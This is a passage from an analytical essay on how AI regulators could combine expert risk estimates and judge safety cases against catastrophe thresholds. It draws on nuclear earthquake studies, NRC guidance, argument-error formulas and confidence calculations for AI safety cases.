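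The case for the arithmetic mean comes from the rules of probability. Suppose that one of the five experts is right and the regulator has no idea which. There is then a 20 percent chance that the risk is 1 in 100, and this alone makes the chance of a catastrophe at least 1 in 500. In general, if $w_i$ is the probability that expert $i$ is right and $p_i$ is that expert's estimate, then

$$\Pr(\text{catastrophe})=\sum_i w_i\,p_i,$$

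which is the arithmetic mean when the weights are equal. For the invented panel to pass, the regulator would have to give the highest estimate a weight below about 0.65 percent. In other words, it would have to be more than 99 percent sure that this expert is wrong.

SaferAI's method uses the arithmetic mean, though SaferAI doesn't emphasize this. Each expert is equally likely to be picked for a run of the simulation, so the average over many runs is the average of the experts' means. Murray and colleagues also take a simple arithmetic mean when they replace people with simulated experts. The expert forecasts of AI catastrophe discussed earlier, however, are medians. Two developers with equally worried experts could therefore report very different figures if one built a risk model and the other ran a survey.

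The arithmetic mean seems the best starting point for a limit on the probability of a catastrophe, because it is the only one of the three rules that gives that probability under a stated assumption. But it gives each expert something close to a veto. On a panel of five, any single estimate above 1 in 2,000 pushes the mean over 1 in 10,000, whatever the other four estimates are.

A regulator can check whether the panel really rejects one member's high estimate by asking the other members how likely it is to be right. An expert who puts the risk at 1 in 33,000 but gives a 5 percent chance that a colleague's estimate of 1 in 100 is right has contradicted themselves, because that chance alone implies a risk of at least 1 in 2,000. The expert should either raise their own estimate or be able to explain why the colleague's view deserves almost no weight.

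### Weighting experts by performance

Equal weighting gives good and bad judges the same influence. The best-known alternative, often called the classical model, was developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke and described in his 1991 book. Analysts ask each expert the real questions along with test questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For every question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

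The analysts then calculate two scores for each expert. The calibration score measures how well the expert's percentiles match the true answers. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5 percent of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45 percent between the 5th percentile and the median, 45 percent between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5 percent above the 95th. This score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would match this pattern at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The combined result is a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions.

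Suppose the five experts, from lowest estimate to highest, earn weights of 30, 30, 20, 15 and 5 percent. The weighted mean is about 1 in 1,900, which is still above the threshold, even though the expert with the highest estimate did worst on the test. If that expert's test score falls below the cutoff, the weighted mean of the other four is well below the threshold, so the choice of cutoff can decide the result. In Cooke's usual procedure, the analysts choose the cutoff that gives the combined panel its best score on the test questions, so the choice doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the catastrophe.

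One advantage of performance weights is that an inspector can recalculate them. Their value for a risk threshold depends on whether experts who do well on the test questions are also good at estimating probabilities of 1 in 10,000, which is much harder to establish.

### The Livermore and EPRI earthquake studies

American nuclear regulators met these problems in the 1980s. In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to assess how likely a large earthquake was along the eastern seaboard, where a strong one had hit Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), working for the industry, then each estimated the yearly chance of strong shaking at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains.

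The National Research Council, which reviewed the episode, reports that the two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order but differed greatly in their probabilities, with Livermore's consistently higher. The means often differed more than the medians, because the mean of numbers that span several powers of ten depends mostly on the largest ones. Livermore at first attributed the disagreement to technical choices, such as the smallest earthquake that each study counted and the formulas for how shaking weakens with distance. These choices explained why the answers differed, but not why competent scientists with much the same data had chosen so differently.

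According to a popular account, a single Livermore expert's high estimates drove the mean. The sponsors of the two studies and the US Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should use experts. In its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the committee confirms that in some studies one expert's indefensibly high probability had swamped everyone else's, producing an answer that nobody, including that expert, considered representative of the field. The committee doesn't name those studies.

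One expert can't be the whole explanation, though. In a 1994 report for the NRC, Sobel, in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, describes what happened when Livermore questioned its experts again. In the 1980s, eleven of them had filled in questionnaires about how often earthquakes of each size occur. They used a standard formula in which $N$ is the expected number of earthquakes and $m$ is the magnitude:

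$$\log_{10} N = a-bm.$$

The experts had to give values for $a$ and $b$ and say how uncertain they were about each. This exaggerates the uncertainty about large earthquakes. Suppose an expert thinks $b$ is between 0.9 and 1.1. If $a$ stays fixed, the predicted number of magnitude 7 earthquakes varies by a factor of $10^{0.2\times7}\approx25$. But the expert probably knows roughly how often magnitude 4 earthquakes occur, and would adjust $a$ to match that rate whenever $b$ changed. The predicted number then varies only by a factor of $10^{0.2\times3}\approx4$.

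In 1992 Livermore interviewed the experts in person, showed them the earthquake record, and asked directly for the number of earthquakes at two chosen magnitudes. Their preferred values hardly changed, but every expert's uncertainty narrowed significantly. Livermore also asked its ground-motion experts again how strongly a site would shake in a given earthquake. With both sets of new answers, the mean yearly probability of strong shaking fell by a factor of 5 to 30, and the medians fell too. The new earthquake rates alone accounted for a factor of about five.

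A plant with a mean of 1 in 2,000 would have moved to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 60,000, and much of that improvement would have come from a better-worded question. Developers of AI risk models ask experts for ranges on many linked quantities, so they could easily make the same mistake, in either direction.

### What the earthquake committee recommended

Budnitz and colleagues concluded that the conflicting results came more from differences in procedure than from differences over geology. They recommended that for the most important studies, a single person or team take responsibility for the final answer. This "technical facilitator/integrator" brings the experts together and has them explain one another's arguments. It then asks each expert first for a personal estimate, and then for an estimate of what all the informed specialists in the field would say, on average, if they had gone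 through the same discussion.

The second stage reflects the committee's aim of representing the whole scientific community, not just the panel. Experts also found it easier to agree on. At the committee's workshops, they disagreed about which ground-motion model they would choose if they could use only one, but they gave very similar answers when the organizers asked them to divide weights among all the models.

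The committee expected equal weights to be appropriate in most cases, but only if

- the experts all depend on the same evidence to the same degree,
- they are equally credible, and
- they are a fair sample of their field.

The committee defined an outlier as an expert whose view is far from the others' and who can't support it with good data or reasoning. Its example was an expert who had been certain that the most destructive category of earthquake would occur throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives that view a weight of 20 percent. If the expert admits that only one seismologist in a hundred would agree, the committee would consider a weight of 1 percent.

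The invented AI panel still fails under this solution. If the highest estimate gets a weight of 1 percent and the other estimates share the rest equally, the mean is about 1 in 7,400, which is above the threshold. The panel would pass only if fewer than about one expert in 150 shared the view behind the highest estimate. High estimates of AI risk are more common than that. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more. They were considering all AI rather than one company's model, but it would be hard to argue that almost no experts share a worried panelist's view.

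The committee also saw little point in arguing over unusually low estimates, because they barely affect the mean. This saves time when experts are assessing earthquakes, but when a company's product depends on the result, only the experts with high estimates have to defend them, possibly against a facilitator whom the company pays. A regulator should choose or approve the facilitator and ask for the reasons behind an estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 as well as one of 1 in 100.

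The facilitator doesn't have to use numerical weights. Suppose two experts disagree because one relies on evidence that the other considers irrelevant. An equal-weight average ignores their arguments, whereas the facilitator can judge the evidence and draw a curve that reflects that judgment. This makes better use of what the experts know, but whether the developer passes then depends partly on the facilitator's opinion, which an inspector can't check by recalculating it. The committee preferred explicit weights where they were feasible, partly because having to defend them discourages extreme positions. Facilitators should almost always follow that preference when the result will be used to prove compliance.

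Analysts have applied the committee's process consistently for decades. It has four levels of increasing complexity, according to later guidance from the NRC.

### From a distribution to a single figure

A panel that agrees on everything still has to choose a number. Suppose all five experts accept the same distribution for the yearly risk. Its median is 1 in 50,000, and they are 95 percent sure that the risk is below 1 in 5,000, which is ten times higher. Analysts often describe such uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. If the 95th percentile is $k$ times the median, then

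$$\sigma=\frac{\ln k}{1.645},\qquad \text{mean}=\text{median}\times e^{\sigma^2/2},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the width of the bell curve. With $k=10$, $\sigma$ is about 1.4 and the mean is 2.7 times the median, or 1 in 19,000. With $k=30$, $\sigma$ is about 2.07 and the mean is 8.5 times the median, or 1 in 5,900. The experts' middle estimate is 1 in 50,000 in both cases, but the mean passes in one and fails in the other. It reaches the limit when the 95th percentile is about 19 times the median.

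| Number compared with the limit | 95th percentile is 10 times the median | 95th percentile is 30 times the median |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 50,000 (passes) | 1 in 50,000 (passes) |
| Mean | 1 in 19,000 (passes) | 1 in 5,900 (fails) |
| Median with a tenfold safety margin | 1 in 5,000 (fails) | 1 in 5,000 (fails) |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 5,000 (fails) | 1 in 1,700 (fails) |
| Top of the range, taken as the 99.9th percentile | 1 in 660 (fails) | 1 in 84 (fails) |

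If the median is below the threshold, the regulator can conclude only that the risk is more likely than not to be below it. That is a weak standard when the developer has the burden of proof.

The mean is justified here for the same reason as when combining experts. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 500, the chance of a catastrophe next year is 1 in 1,000, which is the mean. A regulator that approves many systems can also add up their mean risks to get the expected number of catastrophes.

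The main objection to the mean is that it depends heavily on the upper tail, the part of the distribution that experts know least about. With $k=30$, about two-thirds of the mean comes from the highest 5 percent of the distribution. Those values come from the assumed lognormal curve, and the experts may never have thought about them. A modeler who chose a curve with a thinner tail could get a lower mean from the same median and 95th percentile.

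A rule based on the 95th percentile requires the developer to be 95 percent sure that it complies. This fits the burden of proof well, and it is demanding. With $k=30$, the developer passes only if the median is at most 1 in 300,000. But values above the 95th percentile don't affect the result. If there is a 96 percent chance that the risk is 1 in 1,000,000 and a 4 percent chance that it is 1 in 100, the 95th percentile is 1 in 1,000,000 and the developer passes, even though the mean is about 4 in 10,000, four times the limit.

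The 95th percentile also depends on the size of the panel. On an equally weighted panel of fewer than 20 people, each expert has more than 5 percent of the weight, so one very high estimate determines the 95th percentile. On a panel of 30, each expert has about 3.3 percent, and a lone estimate of 1 in 100 does not affect the 95th percentile, though it would still raise the mean to at least 3 in 10,000. A developer that knew it faced a percentile rule could therefore recruit more people to keep one worried expert from affecting the result.

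The strictest option is to require the whole range to be below the threshold. A lognormal curve has no upper end, so the result depends on where someone decides the range stops. If the rule means that every expert's estimate must be below the threshold, adding panelists can only make passing harder, which would give developers a reason to keep their panels small.

A fixed safety margin doesn't depend on the width of the distribution. Under the mean and percentile rules, narrower ranges help the developer, which gives it a reason to prefer confident experts whether or not their confidence is justified. A tenfold margin on the median removes that incentive, but it offers less protection when uncertainty is greater. With $k=10$, ten times the median is the 95th percentile, while with $k=30$ it is only about the 87th.

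### What American nuclear regulators do

The NRC has used both medians and means. Its 1997 Regulatory Guide 1.165 covered the earthquake that a new plant must be able to withstand and still shut down safely. According to the NRC's *Issue 199*, the guide set the median yearly probability of stronger shaking at 1 in 100,000, a value derived from 29 existing sites. Medians probably appealed partly because they had caused less disagreement than means in the two earthquake studies. In a study of a physics laboratory at Princeton, Jean Savy of Livermore also recommended using median estimates for design.

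Medians can also change. By 2004, preliminary work suggested that the figure for the same 29 sites had risen six- or sevenfold, to 6 or 7 in 100,000. The sites had not become more dangerous, and the estimate rose mainly because researchers had new models of ground motion.

The NRC uses mean estimates of how often a reactor's core will be damaged. In 2010, its staff combined mean earthquake estimates from three studies with data on how much shaking each plant could withstand. They found no plant east of the Rockies where earthquakes would cause core damage more often than 1 in 10,000 per year. But at some plants the estimate had risen by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year, enough for the NRC to keep investigating. It used the comparison as one factor in deciding what to examine next, much as most experts in the AI threshold survey wanted.

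Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes to existing plants, also tells operators to compare means with its numerical guidelines. The NRC would not normally consider a change that raises the yearly chance of core damage by more than 1 in 100,000. It may accept an increase between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 if the total yearly chance remains below 1 in 10,000. These boundaries are deliberately approximate, and NRC staff examine the analysis more closely as a plant gets nearer to one.

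A separate NRC document, NUREG-1855, explains how to handle uncertainty in such comparisons, and EPRI published a companion report so that regulators and industry would use the same approach. The detailed guidance covers a common type of reactor, but the NRC considers the principles suitable for other kinds of facility and other methods of risk assessment.

One of those principles applies directly to AI risk models. An analyst can't always get the mean risk by multiplying the means of the separate steps. Suppose a harmful request has to get past two filters, and each filter lets through either 1 percent or 19 percent of such requests, with equal probability. The mean for each is 10 percent, so multiplying the means gives 1 percent. But if the two filters share the same design, they are probably both good or both bad. The mean share that gets past both is then

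$$\frac{0.01^2+0.19^2}{2}\approx1.8\%,$$

nearly twice as much. A reviewer should ask whether the developer's mean allows for shared weaknesses of this kind.

Nuclear experience also shows that someone has to decide which evidence counts before choosing between a mean and a percentile. George Apostolakis, a member of the earthquake committee, describes an estimate based only on the US count of one core damage accident in 3,839 reactor-years. The resulting distribution for the accident rate per reactor-year has a 5th percentile of 1.4 in 100,000, a mean of 2.6 in 10,000 and a 95th percentile of 7.8 in 10,000. If the mean is compared with a limit of 1 in 10,000, American reactors fail, although the distribution leaves about a one-in-three chance that the true rate is below the limit. Apostolakis rejects the calculation because regulators made major changes after the accident, so today's reactors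 are not comparable with the one that failed. The objection is reasonable, but it replaces a count with a judgment about how much those changes helped.

### Fixing the rule before seeing the estimates

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a system in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with predefined thresholds. The regulator would have to define in advance both the threshold and how to calculate the number compared with it. Otherwise, a developer that could choose among three ways of combining experts' estimates and five ways of summarizing a distribution could calculate fifteen numbers and report any that fell below the threshold.

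This can happen even if the developer is honest. An estimate of 1 in 100 looks much more like a mistake when it is the only thing preventing a release, and the arguments for using the median seem stronger once the mean is above the threshold. Murray and colleagues left out two of the malware workshop's seven participants, which was sensible in a pilot study with nothing at stake. In the invented panel, leaving out one of the five experts lowers the mean from 1 in 490 to 1 in 28,000.

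The earthquake committee recommended that the organizers and the panel agree beforehand on formal grounds for removing an expert. It cites the rules for a study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed site of a nuclear waste store in Nevada. Under those rules, the organizers could consider removing an expert who refused to weigh the competing theories against the data, failed to put in the time, or wouldn't work openly and professionally with others. None of these grounds depends on the size of the expert's estimate. The organizers could still have stretched the first to cover an expert with an unpopular view, so it would help to leave the decision to someone who doesn't know how the removal would change the result.

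The number of rounds should also be fixed in advance. Livermore had good reason to question its experts again because the original questionnaire was flawed. But everyone already knew that Livermore's figures were the high ones, and the new answers lowered them. If a developer can repeat an elicitation until the result falls below the threshold, its final estimate will tend to be too low, even if each round is well run.

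Showing experts the calculated results before they finalize their answers creates a harder problem. The committee wanted this feedback because it helps experts notice when a harmless-looking range implies an absurd number of earthquakes. In a compliance case, experts would also see whether the developer is about to pass. If the arithmetic mean is compared with the threshold, an expert who wanted to stop a release would then know exactly how high an estimate to give. One compromise is to show experts what their answers imply in other terms, such as the number of attempted attacks per decade, without showing the total or the threshold.

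Before the panel meets, the developer could file a short plan with the regulator that states

- how it will combine the experts, including any performance weights and cutoff,
- which number it will compare with the limit, and what shape of distribution it will fit,
- who may exclude an expert or repeat a question, and on what grounds, and
- how many rounds there will be.

The developer should also report enough detail for others to try different rules. When the NRC asked a panel how often reactor pipes and other components would break and let coolant escape, it obtained each panelist's mean, median, 5th percentile and 95th percentile before combining them. With the same four figures from each AI expert, a regulator could see that the invented panel passes on the median but fails on the mean because of a single estimate. The regulator could then ask the expert who said 1 in 100 what the other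 four have missed.

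## Adding the chance that the argument itself is wrong

A panel can follow its filed plan exactly and still give the regulator a bad number if everyone on it uses the same mistaken risk model. In the invented bioweapon chain, multiplying the average attacker's chances understated the risk 63-fold. The experts could have agreed on all of those averages, in which case the spread of their answers would not have revealed the error. A figure such as 1 in 50,000 is the risk only if the reasoning behind it is right, so the final estimate must also account for the chance that the reasoning is wrong. Panels can easily omit this step because nobody asks them about it.

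### A formula for argument error

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to add it. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and let $A$ mean that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

The developer's calculation gives only $P(X\mid A)$, the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. The formula also requires the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of a catastrophe if it is flawed.

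Suppose the argument gives a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000,000, a hundred times better than a limit of 1 in 10,000. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw and that, if there is one, the yearly risk is 2 percent. The total is

$$0.000001\times0.99+0.02\times0.01\approx0.0002,$$

or 2 in 10,000, which is twice the limit. More than 99 percent of it comes from the possible flaw. If the developer refined its estimate to 1 in a billion, the total would still be 2 in 10,000.

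The table gives the total risk for the same argument under other assumptions.

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed is 0.1% | Risk if flawed is 2% | Risk if flawed is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |

Only three of the nine totals meet the limit.

The risk if the argument is flawed is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. It isn't automatically high, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. It is the risk a reviewer would estimate after learning that the argument had failed. For biological weapons, the reviewer might use the survey in which several hypothetical AI abilities raised the median estimate for a large epidemic by 1.2 percentage points. If the risk given a flawed argument is 1.2 percent, the chance of a flaw has to be below about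 0.8 percent. The survey's increase was for AI in general, so it is probably too high for one model, but a developer needs a separate argument to justify a lower figure.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate as higher. A developer might say the same of an estimate of 1 in 1,000,000, but that estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. If a flaw is equally likely to mean that the true risk is zero or 1 in 1,000, the average is 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the estimate.

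A better objection is that the experts may already have allowed for their own mistakes. Someone who estimates the whole risk directly may have raised the estimate for this reason, and a reviewer who then applies the formula would count the same doubt twice. A figure calculated from a chain of steps usually includes no such allowance. The reviewer can check whether a figure includes one by asking the panelists what they would believe about the risk if the chain turned out to be wrong.

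### How often arguments fail

Nobody has good statistics on serious flaws in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues look at other kinds of careful work. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. One statistical model suggests that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious flaws are presumably more common than these rates suggest. In hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

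The chance of a flaw is easier to estimate in parts. Ord and colleagues separate the background theory ($T$), the model built from it ($M$) and the calculations ($C$):

$$P(A)=P(T)\,P(M\mid T)\,P(C).$$

Each kind of failure has happened. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

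An AI risk model can fail in the same ways. The experts may be wrong about what holds attackers back, the modelers may leave out a route or treat linked steps as independent, and someone may mistype a number in the spreadsheet. Suppose a reviewer is 98 percent sure of the theory, 90 percent sure of the model given the theory, and 99 percent sure of the arithmetic. The argument then has about an 87 percent chance of being sound. A developer that estimates the yearly risk at 1 in 50,000 would meet the limit only if the risk would be below about 1 in 1,500 were the argument unsound.

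### The particle collider case

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more strange matter. They were reassured mainly because cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions without destroying the Moon or stars. One influential paper used such evidence to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, in an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the paper's estimate of the risk.

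In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed an important flaw in the safety argument that the experts had missed. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still concluded that the risk was below 1 in a trillion per year.

The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was that it might create dangerous black holes. A 2008 analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. First, several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would decay almost at once. Second, black holes that did not decay would be dangerous only if they could quickly lose their electric charge, which current physics suggests they couldn't. If they kept their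 charge, the ones that cosmic rays produce would have done harm already. Third, if stable, uncharged black holes were possible, either they would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praise this structure but still consider the safety case incomplete. They suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. They then assume only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is seriously flawed. If it were flawed, the chance of disaster would still have to be below 0.15 percent, and they think it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

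CERN ran the collider without disaster, but this is weak evidence about a risk that was small even by the critics' formula. For AI, a limit of 1 in 10,000 is over 600 times looser than the limit in the collider example. If an AI developer's argument also had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, an estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 would meet that limit for almost any probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument. But the physicists had well-tested theories and evidence from billions of years of natural collisions, and an AI risk model with guesses at most of its steps can't plausibly be that reliable.

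Some critics said that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to end the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. AI developers can't give the same answer, because AI could plausibly cause a disaster through biological weapons or cyberattacks.

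The formula could itself be a mistake. Suppose a regulator gives it only a 10 percent chance of being the right approach and otherwise takes the developer's estimate at face value. In the first example, the combined risk is

$$0.9\times0.000001+0.1\times0.0002\approx0.00002,$$

or about 1 in 48,000, which is within the limit. It is still 21 times the developer's figure. The regulator would have to give the formula about even odds before the developer failed.

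### A probability in a claim and confidence in the claim

The claim "the yearly risk is at most 1 in 100,000" contains a probability. Saying "we are 95 percent confident that the yearly risk is at most 1 in 100,000" adds a second one, the probability that the claim is true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare this second probability to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sunshine and has been wrong one time in 20, that record of reliability lets us be 95 percent confident in the prediction.

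Developers of AI safety cases have no such record, so both numbers come from judgment. The numbers also measure different things. If a developer is 90 percent confident that the risk is at most 1 in 1,000,000, there is still a 10 percent chance that the risk is higher, and the developer hasn't said how much higher. It could be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10.

British engineers faced this problem at Sizewell B, the power station whose public inquiry led to Britain's figure of 1 in 10,000 for individuals. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) report in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that the software in the station's main protection system was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it had to act). Industry experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review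 of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted the weaker claim. Extensive testing later supported that claim with high confidence.

Bishop and colleagues describe part of the reasoning at the time roughly as follows: we are reasonably confident that the figure is better than 1 in 10,000, so we can treat the weaker claim of 1 in 1,000 as certain. They examine when such reasoning is valid.

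### The worst-case rule

Suppose an expert says that the risk is at most $p$ and has doubt $x$, so that the expert's confidence in the claim is $1-x$. The expert says nothing else. The most pessimistic beliefs consistent with this put the risk at exactly $p$ if the claim is true, and make failure certain if the claim is false. The overall chance of failure is then

$$(1-x)\,p+x\times1=x+p-xp.$$

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with the risk if the argument is flawed set to 100 percent. The expert can treat the result as the true risk without understating the risk implied by their own beliefs.

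A claim of 1 in 100,000 then meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 only if

$$x\le\frac{0.0001-0.00001}{1-0.00001}\approx0.00009,$$

which means confidence of about 99.991 percent. Out of 100,000 equally well-supported claims, no more than nine could be false. A stricter claim hardly helps, since even a claim of no risk at all requires 99.99 percent. For the running estimate of 1 in 50,000, the figure is 99.992 percent.

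Confusing the two kinds of probability can make a safety case appear to meet a limit when it doesn't. If the case establishes with 99.99 percent confidence that the yearly risk is at most 1 in 10,000, the rule gives a worst-case total of almost 2 in 10,000, which exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000.

In a British study group on nuclear software, someone suggested that operators should be as confident as reasonably practicable, to match their duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. This would have let regulators ask for more evidence without setting a figure that no one could reach, but by 2011 nobody had taken up the idea.

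### What a safety case does to confidence

A safety case usually rests on many smaller claims, each of them uncertain. Barrett and colleagues worked through part of a safety case for an AI system that might help with cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for building and checking such cases.

The main claim in their example is that if a new kind of AI-assisted attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it: monitoring will detect the attack within one day, staff will update the safety case within five more days, and the system will be offline a day after that. Each smaller claim depends on some evidence and an assumption, such as that a successful shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. Adding the assumption that there will be no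 delays between the stages makes seven components, and the main claim depends on all of them.

Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative confidence levels between 60 and 90 percent to the components. They then combined them in two ways. The product method multiplies the seven levels, as if the components were independent:

$$0.6\times0.8\times0.9\times0.9\times0.8\times0.7\times0.8\approx0.17,$$

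which they round to 0.2. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from one. It gives a lower bound that holds whether or not the components are independent. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, so the bound is zero. Neither result would justify a release, although each component taken alone seemed more likely true than false.

To reach 95 percent overall, each component needs about 99.3 percent under either method. Barrett and colleagues consider this very hard to achieve, and their example is only a small part of a full safety case. The worst-case rule asks for about 99.99 percent. Dividing the permitted doubt equally gives

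$$1-\frac{0.0001}{7}\approx99.9986\%$$

for each component, or a doubt of 1 in 70,000. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 210,000 successful shutdown drills in a row to bring the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 in 70,000. For the monitoring claim, no number of drills would be enough, because the monitoring has to detect kinds of attack that nobody has seen. A case with 70 components would allow each a doubt of 1 in 700,000.

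These methods also penalize thoroughness, because each uncertain claim added to the argument lowers the overall score. A developer who lists an uncertain assumption scores worse than one who leaves it out, so a regulator that required a minimum score would reward short safety cases.

Such omissions are a real possibility. The example comes from a published template for AI safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes from the viewpoint of safety engineering. According to the paper, the template offers evidence for its claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Barrett and colleagues' calculation starts only after someone has judged the reasoning sound, so it can't correct for a gap like this.

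People who build safety cases are mostly skeptical of such scores. In interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of numerical confidence and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that confidence in a safety case can't be reduced to a single measurement. Barrett and colleagues agree that the numbers are more useful for comparing versions of an argument than for deciding whether total confidence is high enough, which is the decision a risk threshold requires.

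Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, withdrew their general recommendation of both calculations in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), because the results are always very low for large arguments and take little account of how the claims support one another. But when they reworked the seven-day example, they found that the product was the right calculation, because each stage depends on the success of the one before. They left out the final assumption about delays and got about 22 percent. The result was low because the inputs were low, so a better method wouldn't have raised it.

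### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An obvious objection to the worst-case rule is that a mistake in the safety case doesn't make a catastrophe certain. Bishop and colleagues agree that their rule is too conservative to be useful when an expert has only prior beliefs to go on. If the developer can show that the yearly risk would be no more than some figure below 100% even if its claim were false, it needs much less confidence in the claim.

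| Highest yearly risk if the claim is false | Confidence needed in a claim of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.991% |
| 10% | 99.91% |
| 1% | 99.1% |
| 0.1% | 90.9% |

This reply helps a great deal at a limit of 1 in 10,000. It seems reasonable to think that one flawed risk model doesn't imply a catastrophe every year, or even every ten years. But the 1 percent ceiling needs support from something other than the argument that has failed, and that support may fail too. If there is a 1 percent chance that the ceiling is also wrong, and we assume that catastrophe is certain in that case, the confidence needed in the argument rises from 99.1 to about 99.5 percent.

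A record without failures can help to set the ceiling. Bishop and colleagues consider a protection system that an expert believes, with 99 percent confidence, will fail on no more than 1 in 2,000 demands. Before the system has faced any demands, the worst-case rule supports a figure of only about 1 in 95. After ten demands without a failure it supports 1 in 1,200, and after fifty, 1 in 1,700. The figure improves quickly because even a few demands without a failure rule out the most extreme possibilities, such as a system that is certain to fail.

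Treating each year without an AI catastrophe as a successful demand gives a similar result. When the doubt is small, their formula for the supported risk after $n$ such years simplifies to about

$$p+x\,\frac{n^n}{(n+1)^{n+1}}.$$

With four years of evidence, a claim of 1 in 100,000 needs about 99.89 percent confidence instead of 99.991 percent. After about 40 years, 99 percent would be enough. That is far shorter than the 30,000 years that counting alone would take, because the calculation relies mostly on the expert's prior confidence. It also assumes that the past years are representative of the next one. Models are changing so fast that the four years probably provide less evidence than the calculation assumes.

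### More than one line of argument

Independent arguments for the same claim can reduce doubt much faster than a single argument can. If the claim holds as long as one argument for it is sound, and the arguments fail independently, the doubts multiply. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, software testing leaves a doubt of 5 percent and automated analysis of the code leaves 10 percent, so together they leave 0.5 percent. Two independent arguments with 99 percent confidence each would leave a doubt of 1 in 10,000, almost enough for the worst-case rule. Three with about 95.5 percent each would be enough for a claim of 1 in 100,000.

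No developer has to reach 99.99 percent with a single argument, then. But it does have to show that its arguments don't share a weakness. In the same example, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose only 90 percent confidence that the two methods are independent and sufficiently different. Confidence in the claim falls to 89.5 percent, less than testing provided alone. Their calculation gives no credit at all if independence fails, which seems too harsh. If the testing argument would still stand by itself, the total is

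$$0.9\times99.5\%+0.1\times95\%\approx99\%,$$

so the second argument does help, but the remaining doubt is about twice the 0.5 percent that full independence would leave.

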